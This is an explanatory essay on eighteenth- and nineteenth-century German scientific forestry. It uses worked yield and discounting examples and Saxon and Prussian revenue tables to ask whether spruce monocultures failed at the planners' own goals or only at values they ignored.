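# Did German scientific forestry fail at its own objective, or only at values it left out?

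## What was German scientific forestry, and what is it said to have got wrong?

Scientific forestry is a way of measuring, planning and replanting forests so that their owner can calculate the yield of wood in advance. Officials and foresters in the German states, above all Prussia and Saxony, developed it between about 1765 and 1800. Over the next century, their successors used it to turn much of Germany's mixed and worn-out woodland into even-aged monocultures, which are stands of a single species, usually spruce or pine, with trees of about the same age. Foresters trained in Germany, or in schools with a German curriculum, took the system to British India and the United States.

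The German forests are often cited as a warning about maximizing a single number, but people disagree about what went wrong. In one version, the forests stopped producing the wood the planners wanted. In the other, they kept producing it, but things the planners had never counted were damaged. The best-known account, in *Seeing Like a State* (Yale University Press, 1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott, contains both versions.

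### The fear of running out

Germany became a nation state only in 1871, and even afterwards no central administration ran its forests except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany, according to Hölzl and Oosthoek in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*. In the eighteenth century, each prince had his own forests and forest officials.

Forest ordinances opened with complaints of devastation and predicted a timber famine. Fernow's *A Brief History of Forestry* (1911) describes woods that had grown up to brush after people took the best trees. Cattle ate the seedlings, villagers carried off the fallen leaves, and fires ran through what was left. Wood was the main fuel, and rivers were almost the only way to move it any distance, so a town could run short while trees stood uncut fifty miles away. Prices doubled, trebled or quadrupled in the first half of the century.

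To save wood, princes forbade taverns to hang out green branches as signs, limited the number of houses in a village, and sent inspectors to check that nobody built with more timber than necessary. Joseph II of Austria wanted coffins made of black cloth. Some wood was certainly being wasted. One family used 200 cords of firewood in a year, and the court at Weimar used 1,200 or more.

It is harder to establish how close any of these states came to running out of wood. Hölzl and Oosthoek note that foresters who wrote the history of their own profession often presented scientific forestry as the necessary outcome of over-exploitation, an account that flatters foresters. Fernow was a forester, and his book grew out of lectures to forestry students at Yale, so his gloom probably deserves some skepticism. The ordinances are good evidence that rulers feared a shortage, but weaker evidence of how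 large it was.

### From measuring land to measuring wood

The demand for better figures came largely from finance. German states trained their officials in cameral science, the attempt to manage a ruler's revenues on scientific principles. These officials wanted to know how much firewood and lumber a forest would supply the next year and decades later. Henry Lowood traces what followed in his chapter of Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider (1990), *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century*. Scott drew mainly on Lowood's account.

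The older method set each year's cut by area. A forester estimated how many years his trees needed to mature, divided the forest into that number of equal plots, and cut one plot a year. This worked tolerably for coppice, where the stumps resprout and are cut again within a decade or two, but badly for tall timber. Plots differ more from one another as the trees get older, so equal areas gave unequal amounts of wood, and the forester had no good way to adjust the plan after a storm or a fire.

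Around 1760, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, set out to measure how much wood a forest held. He gave his assistants nails of several colours, one for each size of tree. They walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, and drove a nail of the right colour into every trunk. In the evening he counted the leftover nails and subtracted them from the number he had handed out to find how many trees there were of each size. He knew roughly how much wood a tree of each size held, so he could then estimate the total for the forest.

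Mathematicians then made these rough estimates more precise. Carl Christoph Oettelt calculated a tree's volume by treating it as a cone. He also chopped up stacked cordwood to find out how much of a stack was air, and got 14 to 18 cubic feet in every 110. Carl Wilhelm Hennert measured the volume of wood by putting it in a box and pouring in water until the box was full. These corrections mattered because an error of a tenth in the volume of each tree would produce the same error in the volume of the whole forest and in the revenue forecast.

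Foresters could not measure every tree in a principality, so they measured sample plots, sometimes felling every tree on them, and turned the results into tables for a standard tree. A forester who knew the height and girth of a sixty-year-old pine on good soil could look up how much wood it contained. Later foresters learned from the textbooks of Heinrich Cotta and Georg Ludwig Hartig. Cotta wanted assistants to know the tables so well that they could estimate with a practised glance instead of measuring. In Lowood's view, the chief forester gradually moved from the woods to the desk, where he worked on tables and averages while his staff worked in the forest.

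### A forest of one hundred hectares

Suppose the owner of 100 hectares of spruce lets each stand grow for 100 years before felling it. Planners called this period the rotation, and for German spruce it was often between 80 and 120 years. The word also means one such crop of trees, so foresters speak of the first and second rotation on a piece of land.

Suppose too that the forest contains one hectare of one-year-old trees, one hectare of two-year-olds, and so on up to 100. This is a normal forest, the planners' ideal of equal areas in every age class, though hardly any real forest looks like it. Each year the owner fells the hectare that has reached 100 and replants it. By the next year another hectare has reached 100, so the felling can go on forever. Sustained yield means felling no more than the forest can supply indefinitely.

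To express this as a volume, the owner needs two more tools, a site class and a yield table. A site class grades how well a species grows on a piece of land, and foresters usually judge it by the height of the trees at a given age. A yield table gives the volume of a stand at each age for that species and site class. Fernow credits a forester named Paulsen with the first such tables, in 1795. If the table gives, for illustration, 600 cubic metres for a hectare of 100-year-old spruce, the owner can fell 600 cubic metres a year.

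If the trees grow at a steady pace, each hectare gains 6 cubic metres of wood a year, which is called the increment. The whole forest gains 600, the same amount the owner fells. The growing stock, all the living wood standing in the forest at one time, is about 30,000 cubic metres, so the owner fells about 2 percent of it each year. Real stands grow slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so the true figures would differ, but the order of magnitude is right. Paulsen proposed felling 1.8 percent of the stock each year in beech woods on poor sites and 3.3 percent on the best.

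The normal forest began as a tax assessor's device. An anonymous official in the Austrian revenue service worked it out in 1788 as a way of valuing woods, and foresters later used it to set fellings in woods that were far from normal. A formula that goes back to Huber in 1812, and that Carl Heyer later developed, gives the permitted yearly felling as

I + (Sa − Sn) / e

where I is the increment, Sa the actual growing stock, Sn the stock of a normal forest, and e the number of years the owner allows for putting things right. Suppose the 100 hectares are in poor shape and hold 20,000 cubic metres instead of 30,000, with an increment of only 450. If the owner allows 50 years for the repair, the formula gives 450 − 200, or 250 cubic metres a year. For half a century the owner must take little more than half of what grows. Fernow thought this the most rational method anyone had devised, and reported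 that almost nobody used it. Most states preferred simpler schemes that allotted areas or volumes of wood to successive periods of the rotation.

The example also shows how a failure could stay hidden. Suppose that spruce in the forest in good order grows worse the second time, so that a replanted hectare will hold only 480 cubic metres at age 100. The owner fells the first of these hectares in year 101. Until then every felling yields the full 600, and someone who looked only at the felling records would see nothing wrong. Yet after 50 years half of the forest is gaining 4.8 cubic metres per hectare a year instead of 6, the total increment has dropped to 540 cubic metres a year, and the owner is making up the difference from the growing stock. A careful forester would catch this early, because the height of a thirty-year-old stand already indicates its site class.

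### Why spruce and pine

This arithmetic does not require a single species, but it is much easier in uniform stands, because a table for a standard tree fits best where the trees are alike. Lowood counts "minimum diversity" among the guiding principles of the new forestry, and argues that in the nineteenth century the system produced forests that matched its abstractions. In one of Cotta's teaching examples, his plan turned an irregular patchwork into something close to a chessboard.

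There were also silvicultural reasons. Fernow describes great efforts, especially in northern Germany, to replant bare land and to convert coppice fit only for firewood into conifers. Hartig's rules for regenerating a forest from its own seed, published in 1808, suited beech, but foresters applied them everywhere. Pure even-aged forest became the ideal, and mixed forest largely disappeared. Around 1830 Friedrich Wilhelm Leopold Pfeil, who ran the Prussian forestry school, recommended clear-cutting pine woods and replanting them with one-year-old seedlings from prepared beds. By the 1840s planting young pines with bare roots had become general practice. It was cheap and reliable, but it produced large areas of pure pine, which Fernow considered prone to damage from insects, frost and drought.

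By 1900 conifers covered 67.5 percent of Germany's forest area. Pine made up about two-thirds of that and spruce most of the rest. Scott writes that these conifers replaced diverse old-growth forests, about three-quarters of them broadleaved. That is partly true, but Scott also says that felling had already badly degraded many of the old woods, and the land Fernow describes was often brush, coppice or open waste. Whether a spruce plantation looks like a loss or a recovery therefore depends on whether it is compared with an ancient beech forest or a burnt-over heath.

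### The parable

Scott's book is about how governments simplify what they govern in order to count, tax and control it, and what happens to it once simplified. He says he uses forestry as a metaphor. It comes first in the book because the steps are easy to follow.

Scott says, admitting to slight exaggeration, that officials looked at a forest and saw a single number, the annual revenue from the timber they could extract. That number left out leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit, branches for fencing and kindling, bark for tanning and medicine, and sap for resin. It also left out almost all plants that were not timber, almost all animals that were not game, and what people did in the woods, from grazing and charcoal burning to worship and hiding. These omissions mattered, he argues, because officials went on to rebuild the forest to fit their accounts, clearing the undergrowth, reducing the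 number of species and planting in straight rows. He grants that they never quite managed it, because storms, insects and fire interfered, as did neighbours who went on grazing cattle and taking firewood.

He calls the result "a resounding success" in the short run, which he notes was rather long, since one crop might take eighty years to mature. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, gave more usable fibre, raised the return on forest land and shortened the wait between planting and felling. Foresters had introduced spruce to restore exhausted woods, but the profits of the first rotation were so large that few owners tried to go back to mixed forest. Peasants, however, were already losing grazing, food and materials.

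According to Scott, wood production itself suffered after foresters had planted a second rotation of conifers. The first crop had lived off soil that the older broadleaved forest had built up over a long time. Because spruce needles rot slowly and workers had removed the dead wood and undergrowth, the supply of nutrients failed. Storms brought down trees of the same age together, and insects that specialised in spruce had abundant food. What the planners had ignored thus eventually harmed even the production of wood, their "realm of greatest interest". Scott's only figure for the lost wood, 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations, comes from the German forester Richard Plochmann. Scott applies the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, to the worst cases of this decline, although the word came into common use in the 1980s in the debate on air pollution.

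German foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed, reintroducing spiders, and raising ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after. But the forests were still pure conifer, and Scott regards these efforts as an attempt to imitate an ecosystem without the diversity that had sustained it.

### Two claims that need different evidence

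This can be interpreted in two ways. One is that scientific forestry failed at the objective its planners wrote down, because they wanted a permanent supply of wood and got it for only one rotation. The other is that it met that objective but harmed villagers, birds, wildflowers and the supply of fodder, none of which the objective included.

The best evidence that scientific forestry failed on its own terms would be repeated measurements of the same land showing that second-generation trees were shorter at a given age than the first generation had been. Falling timber growth or revenue across whole states would also count, as would storm and insect damage severe enough to force foresters to fell large areas early and sell the timber cheaply. But the monoculture would have to be the cause of any such decline, and the soil could also have been depleted by villagers raking up fallen leaves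 or by other things the planners did not choose. Even a spruce stand that loses a fifth of its growth may still produce more wood than the beech or scrub it replaced, in which case an owner who cares only about wood would have no reason to regret planting it.

The rival claim holds only if wood yields and income held up or rose through the second rotation and beyond, while the values forestry left out clearly suffered. One confident supporter, Franz Heske, wrote for American foresters in 1938 that nineteenth-century Germany was a shining example of how to turn depleted woods into well-managed forests with "steadily increasing yields". Heske was promoting the system, so his account is limited evidence. Still, he and Plochmann could both be right, because yields can rise across a country as foresters plant wasteland and let the growing stock recover, even while second-generation spruce stands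 do worse than the first.

The planners' tables graded soil through the site class but treated the grade as a fixed property of the land. If pure spruce lowers the grade, the forest yields less timber, and leaving soil change out of the calculations becomes a failure at the stated objective. Scott believes this is what happened, and his two verdicts are compatible because they describe successive stages. The early stage, with its boom in wood and long list of omissions, is easier to accept. His parable depends mostly on the final stage, in which the omissions reduce the wood supply, and his account of that stage rests on one figure from Plochmann.

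### Whose forestry?

Historians have also objected that rational forestry was never a single doctrine committed to monoculture. According to Fernow, Pfeil, for example, first agreed with Hartig's rules, then argued just as narrowly for clearing and replanting, and finally admitted that he had been wrong to generalise and that different conditions needed different treatment. Later in the century Karl Gayer, professor of silviculture at Munich, led a campaign for mixed forest and natural regeneration. Lowood links this reaction to the natural disasters that had struck the monocultures, and adds that the critics kept the quantitative methods and that sustained yield remained sacrosanct.

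The Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman (1874–1943) is a particularly clear case of someone who objected to pure conifer stands because he thought they were a poor way to grow timber. He wanted as much wood as possible from Sweden's forests and spent his career at a state institute set up for that kind of research. He thought monoculture was irrational and that rational management started from the soil and species on a given site. This often meant mixing species, because the leaves of broadleaved trees improved the ground for conifers. After touring central Europe in 1921, he contrasted a "mathematical" forestry, whose uniform stands he considered lifeless and unprofitable, with a "biological" forestry that he expected to do better. He was also a board member and for a time president of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, but he wanted to protect untouched land and did not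 try to stop any large industrial project. He even recommended clearcutting in Sweden's boreal forests, where he believed the soil needed the sun.

Some of the harshest critics of monoculture shared the planners' goal of a high and lasting yield but rejected pure spruce as the means. It is less clear how far this defends scientific forestry. Scott mentions these German dissenters in an endnote, but replies that their opponents' early success led Germany to export the opponents' view. Within Germany, the dissenters had made limited headway by 1911, when Fernow judged that clearing and replanting had, on the whole, made the most progress.

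## What did the planners say they wanted?

Some foresters who wanted a high and lasting yield from a forest meant wood, and others meant money. By the 1860s an influential group in Saxony judged a forest by the interest it earned on the capital tied up in it. A forest can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so whether scientific forestry failed at its own objective depends partly on which planners' goal we use.

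### A supply that lasts

Historians usually start from *Sylvicultura oeconomica* (1713) by Hans Carl von Carlowitz, who ran the mining administration of Saxony. *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry* (Schmithüsen, 2013) reports that the Saxon mines employed about 10,000 miners and that Carlowitz had to find wood and charcoal for the smelting furnaces. Woodcutters had been stripping the forests for generations. Carlowitz attacked owners who cleared their woods for a quick profit, and argued that the wood would run out unless someone systematically replanted the cut areas. He wanted a "continuing, stable and sustained use" of wood, and thought the country could not survive without it.

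Carlowitz also recommended better-insulated houses and more efficient furnaces. This suggests that he wanted a secure supply of wood more than the largest possible harvest, since a state that burns less wood needs a smaller harvest.

The idea was older than his book. Hamberger (2013), in *Von der Sylvicultura zur Waldkultur*, quotes a 1661 forest ordinance for the salt works at Reichenhall in Bavaria, which required the young forest to be ready for cutting before the old one ran out. Warde, in *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011), traces the German term for sustained use to the 1650s. In 1757 Wilhelm Gottfried Moser, an administrator and forester, argued that a lasting economy was both just and prudent, because people must live for others and for posterity as well as for themselves.

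### As much as possible, but no less later

Georg Ludwig Hartig, who later ran Prussia's state forests, wrote that a wise forest administration should set the yield of its woods as high as possible, but should use them so that descendants can draw "at least as many advantages" as the living generation takes. He was asking for maximum yield under a constraint. Schmithüsen dates the sentence to Hartig's textbook of 1795. Schmidt, in *Die Wurzeln der Nachhaltigkeit liegen im Wald*, dates it to 1810 and interprets it as a contract between generations.

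Hartig planned by volumes of wood that he meant to keep constant over time, while Heinrich Cotta, the other great textbook writer of the period, planned by equal areas, as Cronjäger (2023) explains in *On Cutting Forests and Avoiding Pasting*. The difference matters if growth declines. Under Cotta's scheme, foresters keep cutting the same area and get less wood from it. Under Hartig's, they must cut a larger area to reach the planned volume, and they run out of mature trees early unless somebody revises the plan.

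Cotta was more explicit about soil. In *Cotta's Preface* (1902), an English reprint of the preface to his manual on silviculture, he wrote that the good forester "takes the highest yield from the forest without deteriorating the soil", while the poor forester neither obtains this yield nor preserves the soil's fertility. Cotta did not expect anyone to meet this standard fully. He compared the forester with a physician, who cannot stop people from dying but ought not to kill them. He thought that taking wood, pasture and fallen leaves from a forest would make it poorer even under the best management. He wrote that the descendants of Germany's giant oaks and firs, growing where the old trees had stood, were already failing before they reached a quarter of the old trees' volume.

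By Cotta's standard, even a good forester lets the forest get worse, but "only where it cannot be helped". To show that a forester failed, a critic would have to show that the soil deteriorated and that some other treatment, under the same demands for wood and leaves, would have prevented it.

### The quarrel over interest

Money was among the planners' aims from early on. Georg Heinrich Zincke, a writer on cameral science, proposed in 1755 that foresters value a forest by its discounted future income, according to *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought* (Viitala, 2016). Discounting marks down future money to allow for the interest that money in hand would earn. At 3 percent interest, 9.40 marks lent today grow to about 100 marks in 80 years, so 100 marks due in 80 years are worth about 9.40 marks now.

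In 1849 Martin Faustmann, a young forester from Hesse, published the formula that now bears his name. Suppose that a piece of bare land will yield timber worth R every T years for ever, that it costs nothing to plant or look after, and that the owner can earn interest at a rate r elsewhere. The first harvest is worth R/(1+r)^T today, the next R/(1+r)^(2T), and so on. The whole series adds up to

R / ((1+r)^T − 1)

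which is the value of the land. Faustmann's own version also included planting and administration costs and the income from thinnings, the trees that foresters remove early to give the rest more room. Others had got there before him. Viitala found the essentials in a book of 1730 by the English surveyor John Richards, and a German use of them by Johann Wilhelm Hossfeld in 1805.

Max Robert Pressler, a professor of forest mathematics, turned the valuation into a rule that an owner should cut a stand once its yearly gain in value no longer covers the interest on the standing timber and the land. Following the rule gives the land its highest value and therefore the highest soil rent, which is the net return to forest land after compound interest on all costs. Pressler campaigned hard for net-yield forestry in a series of pamphlets, beginning with *Die Forstwirthschaft der sieben Thesen* ("forestry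 of the seven theses", 1865). Friedrich Judeich, director of the forest academy that Cotta had founded at Tharandt in Saxony, applied the same approach to planning whole forests. His textbook on the subject, *Die Forsteinrichtung*, had reached its sixth edition by 1904.

Prussia's state foresters mostly preferred a simpler target, the highest yearly net income from the whole forest. They subtracted the year's expenses from the year's timber sales and charged no interest on the trees left standing.

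The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hectare of spruce is worth 7,000 marks at age 70 and 18,000 marks at age 120. Felling at 70 brings in an average of 100 marks per hectare a year, and felling at 120 brings in 150, so a forester who wants the highest net income waits until 120. But at 3 percent interest, Faustmann's formula gives a land value of about 1,010 marks for the 70-year rotation and about 530 for the 120-year one. Between those ages, the stand's value grows by less than 2 percent a year. An owner who felled it at 70 and lent out the 7,000 marks at 3 percent would have about 30,700 marks fifty years later, plus a second crop already fifty years old.

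Some foresters have replied that interest is irrelevant in a normal forest, which has equal areas of every age, because a stand matures every year and nobody has to wait. Viitala considers this an illusion, and the example supports him. The owner could shorten the rotation by selling the oldest stands, and invest the proceeds.

A better defence of the Prussian position is that Prussia differed from an ordinary owner. The state owned so much forest that if it shortened its rotations, the extra small timber would lower the price and undermine the case for shortening them. A state may also want large timber for its own sake, or for future generations. Fernow's *Economics of Forestry* (1902) contrasts private enterprise, which knows "only the immediate future", with the state as guardian of its future members.

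Hamberger, who calls the soil-rent doctrine a narrowing, writes that it made pure conifers on short rotations look far superior because its followers left out the risks of monoculture and everything the forest did besides earn money. Faustmann's formula can easily include risk. If one stand in ten is likely to be lost, the expected harvest is 0.9R, and a planner who enters R has miscalculated his own goal. But clean water enters the formula only if someone pays for it, so a planner who ignores it may still have calculated the soil rent correctly.

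Karl Gayer, the Munich professor who campaigned for mixed forest, complained in 1886 that foresters were cutting rotations from 100 to 140 years down to 70 or 80, because keeping so much timber standing no longer met the requirements of soil rent. Slow-growing oak would hardly have a place in such a forest. But Pressler's soil-rent doctrine came too late to explain the early conifers. Pfeil was already recommending that pine be clear-cut and replanted around 1830, thirty years before Pressler published it, so it would be odd to judge the first plantations mainly by their rate of return.

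### Five goals

These writers had at least five goals between them.

| Goal | Who held it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest volume of wood | Hartig and Cotta, within limits | Another species or treatment would have grown more wood on the same land over several rotations |
| Even yearly flow | Hartig | The yearly felling has to drop, or swings widely |
| Highest net income | Most Prussian state foresters | Another treatment would have left more money each year after expenses |
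| Highest return on capital | Pressler and Judeich | At the chosen rate of interest, the land is worth less than it would be under another treatment |
| Undiminished use by posterity | Carlowitz, Moser and Hartig | A later generation gets less from the forest than an earlier one |

Whether the planners met their goals for volume, net income and return on capital depends on how their forests compared with whatever else the land could have carried. A fall in growth from one rotation to the next is therefore not enough to show that they missed any of these goals. Such a fall would mean that they failed to maintain an even flow of timber and keep their promise to posterity, however well spruce did against beech, because those goals are judged against the past.

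A storm or a change in prices can also cause a forest to meet one goal and miss another. A gale that blows down ten years' worth of timber in one night ruins the even flow, though the forest may still grow as much wood over the century as anyone had hoped. If timber prices double, net income can rise while the volume of wood falls by a quarter.

### What a lost quarter is worth

Suppose a hectare yields timber worth 10,000 marks every 80 years, and the owner discounts future income at 3 percent, the rate Hamberger reports for the soil-rent school. If we ignore costs, the bare land is worth 1,037 marks. Now suppose spruce exhausts the soil, so every harvest after the first is worth only 7,500 marks.

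The first harvest is unaffected. Once the owner has felled it, in year 80, the land will be worth a quarter less than it would have been, and that loss is still 80 years away. If d is the fraction by which later harvests fall short, the land today loses the fraction

d / (1+r)^T

of its value. With d at 25 percent this comes to 2.35 percent, or 24.37 marks. Later owners will be 2,500 marks short at every harvest for ever, and the planter can write the whole of it off for about the price of a few seedlings.

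The conflict is sharper if the alternative is a mixed wood that leaves the soil intact and brings in 9,000 marks every 80 years. At 3 percent, the land is worth about 1,013 marks under spruce, even allowing for the ruined soil, and about 934 under the mixed wood, so Pressler's rule favours spruce. But by the end of the second rotation the mixed wood has brought in more money, 18,000 marks against 17,500, and it gains another 1,500 with every rotation after that. If both kinds of timber sell at the same price per cubic metre, it has also grown more wood. Planting spruce has then succeeded as an investment but failed on long-run volume and net income, and it has plainly broken any promise of an equal yield for later generations.

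The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 1 percent, the same exhausted soil would cost the planter about 11 percent of the land's value, and the mixed wood would be the better investment.

If a planner who used 3 percent wanted only a return on capital, and knew what spruce would do to the soil, it is hard to say he failed by his own standards. He made a good bargain and could even have compensated his successors. If he had put 24.37 marks in a bank at 3 percent, and everyone had left the money alone, the account would have held about 2,760 marks after 160 years. That is enough to make up the 2,500 marks missing from the second harvest and leave 260, which would grow back to 2,760 in time for the third.

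This assumes that the deposit would keep its value for a very long time, but the hyperinflation of 1923 alone would have wiped out such a deposit in marks. And unless the owner sets the money aside, his successors get only the poorer soil.

The planner's indifference also does not last, because an owner in year 80 who values the land with the same formula gets 778 marks instead of 1,037. By the school's own method, the land has lost a quarter of its value. The loss looked small in the first valuation only because it was still far off. Faustmann's series also has the same R at every harvest, so a planner who used it without a correction was forecasting that the land would go on yielding as before. That forecast could be badly wrong even where the mistake would not have changed his decision.

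Most of the planners did not discount future harvests. Viitala describes a long German tradition of avoiding discounting and aiming for a flow of timber that never declines. Foresters in that tradition would give losing a quarter of the wood in 160 years the same weight as losing it today.

### Does the promise to posterity cover the soil?

Hartig's sentence about descendants concerns what later generations can get out of the forest, whatever the cause of any loss. A forester who reduces the harvest by wearing out the soil therefore breaks Hartig's promise just as one who fells too much does, even though the sentence does not mention soil.

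It is less clear what Hartig counted as an advantage. He was probably thinking of wood and the money from it, though the word is broad enough to include grazing, fodder and firewood. The sentence comes from a manual on assessing forests, whose title described it as a way to determine their yield of wood, and it follows a remark about how much wood an administration may hand out. If he meant only wood and money, his promise covered the soil only as far as it affected timber, and did not cover grazing for villagers' grandchildren.

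Hartig compared descendants with "the now-living generation", so his standard applies to each generation in turn. Those who felled an exceptionally good first crop of spruce had a duty to leave as much to the next generation. Even a disappointing second crop might give more wood than the worn-out woods of 1800, which were all that Hartig's own generation had, but that would not fulfil this duty. If they knew that the soil would not produce such a good crop again, they should have taken less of it or planted something else.

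Carl Heyer came closer to naming the soil in 1841. He considered a forest sustainably managed if foresters regenerated every felled stand, so as to maintain the soil intended for growing wood. But an owner could meet this standard by replanting spruce on every clearing, even if the soil grew steadily poorer, so Heyer may have meant only that forest land should stay under trees.

Cotta is clearer, since he made undamaged soil a condition of the highest yield. He also explained why foresters might break that condition without noticing. Trees take so long to grow, he wrote, that foresters can prescribe a method that is good only for a time and later does harm.

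## Did the new forests bring in more wood and money?

Although Cotta worried about the long run, the new management brought in more wood and much more money in the short run, which in forestry can mean most of a century. The best record comes from the state forests of Saxony, where systematic management began around 1817. These forests covered about 174,000 hectares in one of the most crowded and industrial parts of Germany.

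| Saxon state forests, yearly average | 1817–26 | 1854–63 | 1884–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felling, cubic metres per hectare | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Share sold as timber, not firewood | 17% | 48% | 79% |
| Gross revenue, marks per hectare | 18 | 37 | 69 |
| Expenses, marks per hectare | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Net revenue, marks per hectare | 10 | 25 | 45 |

The amounts are in marks, at 4.2 to the US dollar. Until the 1870s Saxony used thalers, each worth three marks.

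Over about seventy years, the amount of wood felled rose by half, gross revenue nearly quadrupled, and net revenue rose more than four and a half times. Figures for 1864 to 1868 fit this trend, with the forests yielding about 5 cubic metres of wood a year per wooded hectare. They made a yearly net profit of about 1.66 million thalers on 288,133 Saxon acres, or 31 marks a hectare. Storms blew down whole tracts of forest in 1866 and 1868, so some of this wood was unplanned salvage.

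Prussia's state forests were more than ten times as large, with a lot of pine on poor, sandy soil, and they earned far less per hectare. Their income also rose, as it did in the other large states.

| Net revenue of state forests, marks per hectare | 1830 | 1850 | 1870 | 1890 | 1895 | Timber share, 1895 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 50% |
| Bavaria | 5 | 7 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 50% |
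| Saxony | 11 | 17 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 79% |
| Württemberg | 9 | 12 | 27 | 35 | 40 | 53% |
| Baden | 17 | 31 | 43 | 38 | 43 | 44% |

Prussia also felled more wood. Its state forests supplied about 300 million cubic feet a year in the later nineteenth century. *Forests and Employment in Germany* (Sparhawk 1938) gives an average of 390 million for the ten years to 1935, from a smaller area than Prussia had owned before the First World War. Felling per hectare had therefore risen by at least 30 percent.

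### What a cubic metre fetched

Dividing gross revenue by the volume of wood felled gives a rough price for Saxon wood, which rose from about 4.3 marks per cubic metre in 1817–26 to about 11 marks in 1884–93. If the price had not changed, the extra wood would have added 9 marks a hectare to gross revenue. Gross revenue actually rose by 51 marks a hectare, so most of the increase came from the higher price.

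The Saxon administration's report, *Darstellung der königl. Sächs. Staatsforstverwaltung und ihrer Ergebnisse* (1865), lets us separate price from volume over a shorter period. Between 1854 and 1863 the value of the wood felled rose by 47 percent, from 1.52 to 2.24 million thalers. The average price of a Klafter, the local measure for stacked wood, rose by 27 percent, so the volume must have grown by about 16 percent.

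Part of the higher price reflects a better product, because timber sold for more than firewood. Suppose timber always sold for twice as much. Going from 17 percent timber to 79 percent would then raise the average price by 53 percent, even if neither kind of wood became more expensive. The other 66 percent would come from higher prices for the same kinds of wood. That is close to the 74 percent rise in the average price of wood in Prussia between 1830 and 1880. A better product explains little of the Prussian rise, because timber's share there grew only from 26 percent in 1850 to 29 percent in 1880, before jumping to 47 percent by 1890.

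Whether this made the state richer in real terms depends on what it bought. Wood prices in Prussia rose faster than those of wheat and rye but more slowly than those of potatoes, beef and butter, so a cubic metre of wood bought more bread in 1880 than in 1830 but less meat.

Railways account for some of the increase, because they gave remote forests a market for their wood without changing how the trees grew. In 1860 wood cost six times as much in Prussia's most expensive district as in its cheapest, but by 1890 it cost only 2.2 times as much.

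Changes in how states sold and guarded their wood had a similar effect. According to Fernow, governments early in the century still thought they should keep state wood cheap for industry. Later they auctioned it to the highest bidder, which raised the treasury's income at buyers' expense without the forest producing any more wood. From 1879 import duties also protected German growers. Fernow adds that wood theft was rampant early in the century and fell to a minimum after 1850. Wood that villagers would once have stolen was now recorded as yield.

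Prices do not explain everything, however. In Prussia the average price of wood was slightly lower in 1890 than in 1880, yet net revenue per hectare rose by about two-fifths. The state must have sold more wood from each hectare or spent less on getting it.

### Income or capital?

Foresters could have reached the higher fellings by cutting into the growing stock. If growth in the Saxon forests had stayed at 4.2 cubic metres per hectare a year, the felling beyond growth would have totalled roughly 55 cubic metres per hectare by about 1890. A normal forest that yields 6 cubic metres per hectare a year holds about 300, so seventy years of rising harvests could have used up less than a fifth of the stock.

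A rise in growing stock alongside the rise in felling would rule this out, but the Saxon returns above cover only wood sold and money received. The Saxon planting rate gives some cause for concern. From 1864 to 1868 foresters planted an average of 4,297 Saxon acres a year, out of about 277,000 under trees. At that pace they would have renewed the whole forest in 64 years, well short of the usual rotation. But the planting included conifers to fill up broadleaved stands, and some of it must have repaired storm damage, so the ordinary fellings covered a smaller area than the planting.

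The evidence for Germany as a whole is more reassuring. Around 1900 its forests yielded about 3.5 cubic metres per hectare a year, counting branches and stumps. Sparhawk's figures for 1925 to 1929 work out at about 3.8, and he reports that felling and growth roughly balanced. If foresters in the late nineteenth century had been felling more wood than grew, their successors should have had to cut back, but they had not done so a generation later.

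The ages of the stands are harder to interpret. In 1900 half of Germany's spruce area had trees under 40 years old, and only 16 percent had trees over 80. In a normal forest with a rotation of 100 years, the shares would be 40 and 20 percent. Based on a yield table for the best land, the spruce forests held an estimated seven-eighths or so of their normal stock. Owners may have cut old stands too fast, but they had also planted a great deal of new spruce, which would make the forest younger even without overcutting. Beech had the opposite pattern, with 11 percent of its area under 20 years old and 36 percent over 80. Young spruce covered three times as much land as young beech.

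The state kept more old timber standing than neighboring private owners did. Sparhawk cites an estimate for the Bavarian Forest, a mountain region in eastern Bavaria, that trees over 60 years old made up 47 percent of the spruce in the state forests and 19 percent in the farm woods, where owners had overcut, grazed cattle and raked litter from the forest floor.

On this evidence, most of the extra wood probably came from growth. The case for Saxony is incomplete, because even a careful administration could have cut as much wood as Saxony did in 1884–93 by using up a modest part of its reserve.

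### Trees older than the reform

Even if the extra wood was true growth, monoculture may not have produced it. In 1863 the oldest tree planted under the new Saxon management was 46 years old, too young to fell on a rotation of 80 years or more. Nearly all the timber that Saxony sold in the first half of the record came from woods that predated this management, whether planted or self-seeded. In 1893 the oldest of the new trees was 76, and the state had just begun to harvest them in any quantity.

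Young plantations could still affect the harvest before they were ready for final felling. Foresters sold the trees they thinned out, and over a whole rotation these thinnings might equal 20 to 40 percent of the volume of the final felling. Planners who saw young stands growing well could also have the old ones felled sooner. But the first gains in felling and revenue probably came more from orderly management than from spruce, since foresters now knew what timber they had, stopped some of the theft and restocked the clearings.

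Recovery from earlier overuse would have raised growth under almost any species. According to the same yield table, a spruce stand on the best land adds about 13 cubic metres per hectare a year in its fourth decade and about 7 in its tenth. Land that had been brush in 1830 and young forest in 1870 was therefore growing fastest when the statistics looked most impressive. Some of that growth was temporary, because a forest with an even spread of ages grows more slowly than one full of forty-year-old trees.

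The decline of litter raking, the removal of fallen leaves and needles for bedding and manure, also helped. The litter that falls on a hectare of dense forest in a year contains roughly 13 to 67 kilograms of nitrogen, plus potash, lime and phosphoric acid. Farmers who carried it away took these nutrients from the forest for their fields. Sparhawk reports that state forests in the Upper Palatinate, impoverished by centuries of litter removal, yielded only about two-fifths as much timber per hectare as those in the Bavarian Forest. The two regions also differ in soil and climate, so raking cannot account for the whole gap, but even half of it would be larger than the entire rise in Saxon fellings.

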